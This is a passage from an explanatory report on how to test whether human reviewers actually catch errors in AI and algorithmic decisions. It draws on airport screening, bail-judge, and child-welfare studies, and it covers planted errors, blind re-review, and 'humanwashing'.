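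If a test has reliability *r*, making it *k* times as long raises the reliability to *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Going from 100 fakes to 200 therefore raises the reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82, and 400 fakes raise it to 0.90. This formula matched the airport's data well. An office that gives each caseworker 40 planted cases shouldn't use the results to decide who needs retraining, but it can combine them to estimate the whole team's performance.

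The test became less informative as scores rose. In the first half-year, 93 fakes per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but in the last it took 189. By then most screeners were finding nearly all the fakes, so their scores hardly differed. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the fakes.

Screeners sometimes recognise a fake because it looks artificial. A projected bomb may appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 professional screeners on 600 images from an airport. About one image in six had such a flaw. Odd angles made threats easier to find, while impossible positions had no detectable effect.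 The researchers estimated that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The flaws distorted the score only slightly, but the study did not measure the effect of seeing the same fakes for years.

Covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through security, can be used to check whether screeners who spot the fakes also spot real threats. Using 1,184 covert tests, Buser and colleagues found that screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had about one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items on average, a lower rate than for the fakes. Scores on the fakes are therefore more useful for ranking screeners than for predicting how many real threats they will catch. The system also recorded no usable rate of false alarms, so the researchers couldn't tell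 whether a screener scored well by stopping too many bags.

The invented office can make its planted errors from closed claims whose correct answers it has established. It should base them on mistakes the AI has really made, keep the AI's confident wording, and use current dates and unfamiliar names. The software must stop any planted decision before it reaches a real claimant. Even good planted errors cover only mistakes that somebody already knows about. For example, the office won't plant a misreading of one employer's new payslips if nobody has realised that the software misreads them.

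### Blind re-review

An office can look for undetected errors by having experienced staff re-judge a random sample of finished claims. They should see the documents but not the AI's answer, the first caseworker's answer or whether the claim involved an override. Otherwise they may anchor on the decision they are testing.

The office should sample overrides and approvals separately. Caseworkers make 490 overrides a month, so experienced staff could re-review all of them in 49 hours and find that 300 were right and 190 wrong. Re-reviewing 500 of the 9,510 approvals would take another 50 hours and find about ten missed errors. From that sample, the month's total of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 350, which puts the detection rate between 46% and 77%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 40 planted errors, which would take only four hours, but it covers the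 errors the AI really makes.

Those figures assume the second judgement is always right. If the re-reviewers get 10% of claims wrong, as the office's caseworkers do when they work alone, they will disagree with about 58 of the 500 approvals, although only about ten of the 500 are errors. An office that counted every disagreement as a missed error would greatly underestimate its caseworkers. It therefore needs someone who has time to settle the disagreements by examining the file and perhaps phoning the claimant. A call can also reveal errors that the documents don't show.

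If the office sends some claims to human reviewers and leaves the rest to the AI, its random sample of claims the AI would have decided alone needs the same re-review, because appeals are no substitute for it.

### Results with and without the human

To find out whether the check is worth having, the office must compare its results with those of the AI alone. For yes-or-no claims, it already has most of the data. Where the caseworker agrees with the AI, the answer is the same with or without the check, so only the overrides make a difference. Re-reviewing the overrides, which takes 49 hours in the invented office, is therefore enough to show whether the check reduces errors, even if the office doesn't yet know how many errors the check misses. In this example, the good overrides outnumber the bad ones by 110, so the check does reduce errors.

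A change in decisions alone is not evidence of improvement. Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, adds that the recommendations changed decisions even when the algorithm's predictions did not. Albright suggests that judges have less to lose from a mistake when a recommendation lets them share the blame with the algorithm. The comparison shows that the recommendations influenced judges, but it does not show whether their decisions became more accurate.

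Bail decisions are hard to evaluate because we can observe whether released defendants miss a court date or are arrested again, but not whether detained defendants would have done so. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to overcome this problem with data from a large US city, where judges saw each defendant's risk scores and a recommendation they could override.

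The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. The judge had detained some of those people, so their outcomes were missing. But the city assigned judges to cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the differences between these judges to estimate what would have happened if the court had released everyone below a given score.

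By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion added 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar kinds of defendants, so the override rate would not have distinguished them. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another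 defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

These results depend on the estimate of what detained defendants would have done. Without it, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The comparison also assumes that judges aimed only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, which is their legal task in that city. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for each type of misconduct separately and for different groups of defendants. Still, they studied one city and one tool, and other courts may differ. Their findings support measuring each judge's overrides rather than banning them, since a ban would also stop the judges who improve on the algorithm.

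### When child-welfare screeners corrected the score

Staff discretion seems to have helped in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, staff there who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 that estimates the chance of later events, such as a child's removal from home. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

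A technical fault temporarily fed wrong data into the tool, so some workers saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. The fault worked much like planting errors in real cases to test the workers, although most of the errors were small and they were not placed at random.

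Workers partly corrected for the wrong scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those where the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low then received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. When the tool wrongly marked a case as requiring investigation, workers investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases marked that way. They were less successful with scores that were too high, and showed little sign of noticing such errors outside the highest range.

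Workers could hear the caller's account and look up the family's correct records, so they had evidence that contradicted the faulty score. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior staff who had worked without the tool. The protection may therefore weaken as experienced staff leave.

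The study can't show whether workers realised that a score was wrong or just gave more weight to the call. Its main standard for judging decisions was also the corrected score, while the bail study used what defendants went on to do. The Allegheny results are good evidence that people can limit the damage from a malfunctioning tool, but they don't show that the workers would have made better decisions than the same tool working properly.

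Workers also seem to have made the outcomes less unequal. If the tool had decided alone which calls to investigate, at a comparable overall rate, it would have selected two-thirds of the Black children and about half of the others (Pulitzer Center). *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues) found that workers' decisions reduced this gap. The researchers' summary of the same title (GroupLens, 2022) describes one worker who checked old criminal records only for evidence of drug abuse, reasoning that a prison term ten years earlier wasn't evidence about the present. A smaller gap between groups doesn't prove that individual decisions were more accurate. But an office that measured only total errors would miss this effect of human review, so it should also compare results for different groups.

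### After a failed test

The office should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever rate it finds. It should then change the part of the check that failed.

| What the tests find | What the office can change |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers catch planted errors when they can't see the AI's answer but miss them when they can | Move the check so that they judge first |
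| They miss errors because the file contains only the software's misread figures | Move the check to before the AI runs, and compare the figures with the documents |
| They catch most errors they see, but many others are in claims they never see | Change the routing |
| They make more wrong overrides than right ones | Send them only claims the AI is more likely to get wrong |
| Two caseworkers catch hardly more errors than one | Keep their answers separate, or give them different things to examine |

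The office must then test again with new plants, because caseworkers may remember the old ones. It needs about 80 plants before the change and 80 after to have a good chance of seeing a rise in the detection rate from 60% to 80%. With 20 each time, it could easily miss a real improvement or mistake luck for one.

If no affordable arrangement passes, the office should stop saying that a person checks the AI's decisions. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) define the term as making a system look safer by mentioning a "human in the loop" who has no evident effect on its decisions. They suggest asking whether there is any evidence that the person affects those decisions. An office that can't provide this evidence should remove the assurance from its letters and judge the AI by how well it performs alone. It may also have to stop the AI from refusing claims, because rewording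 a letter doesn't give the office legal permission to automate the decision.
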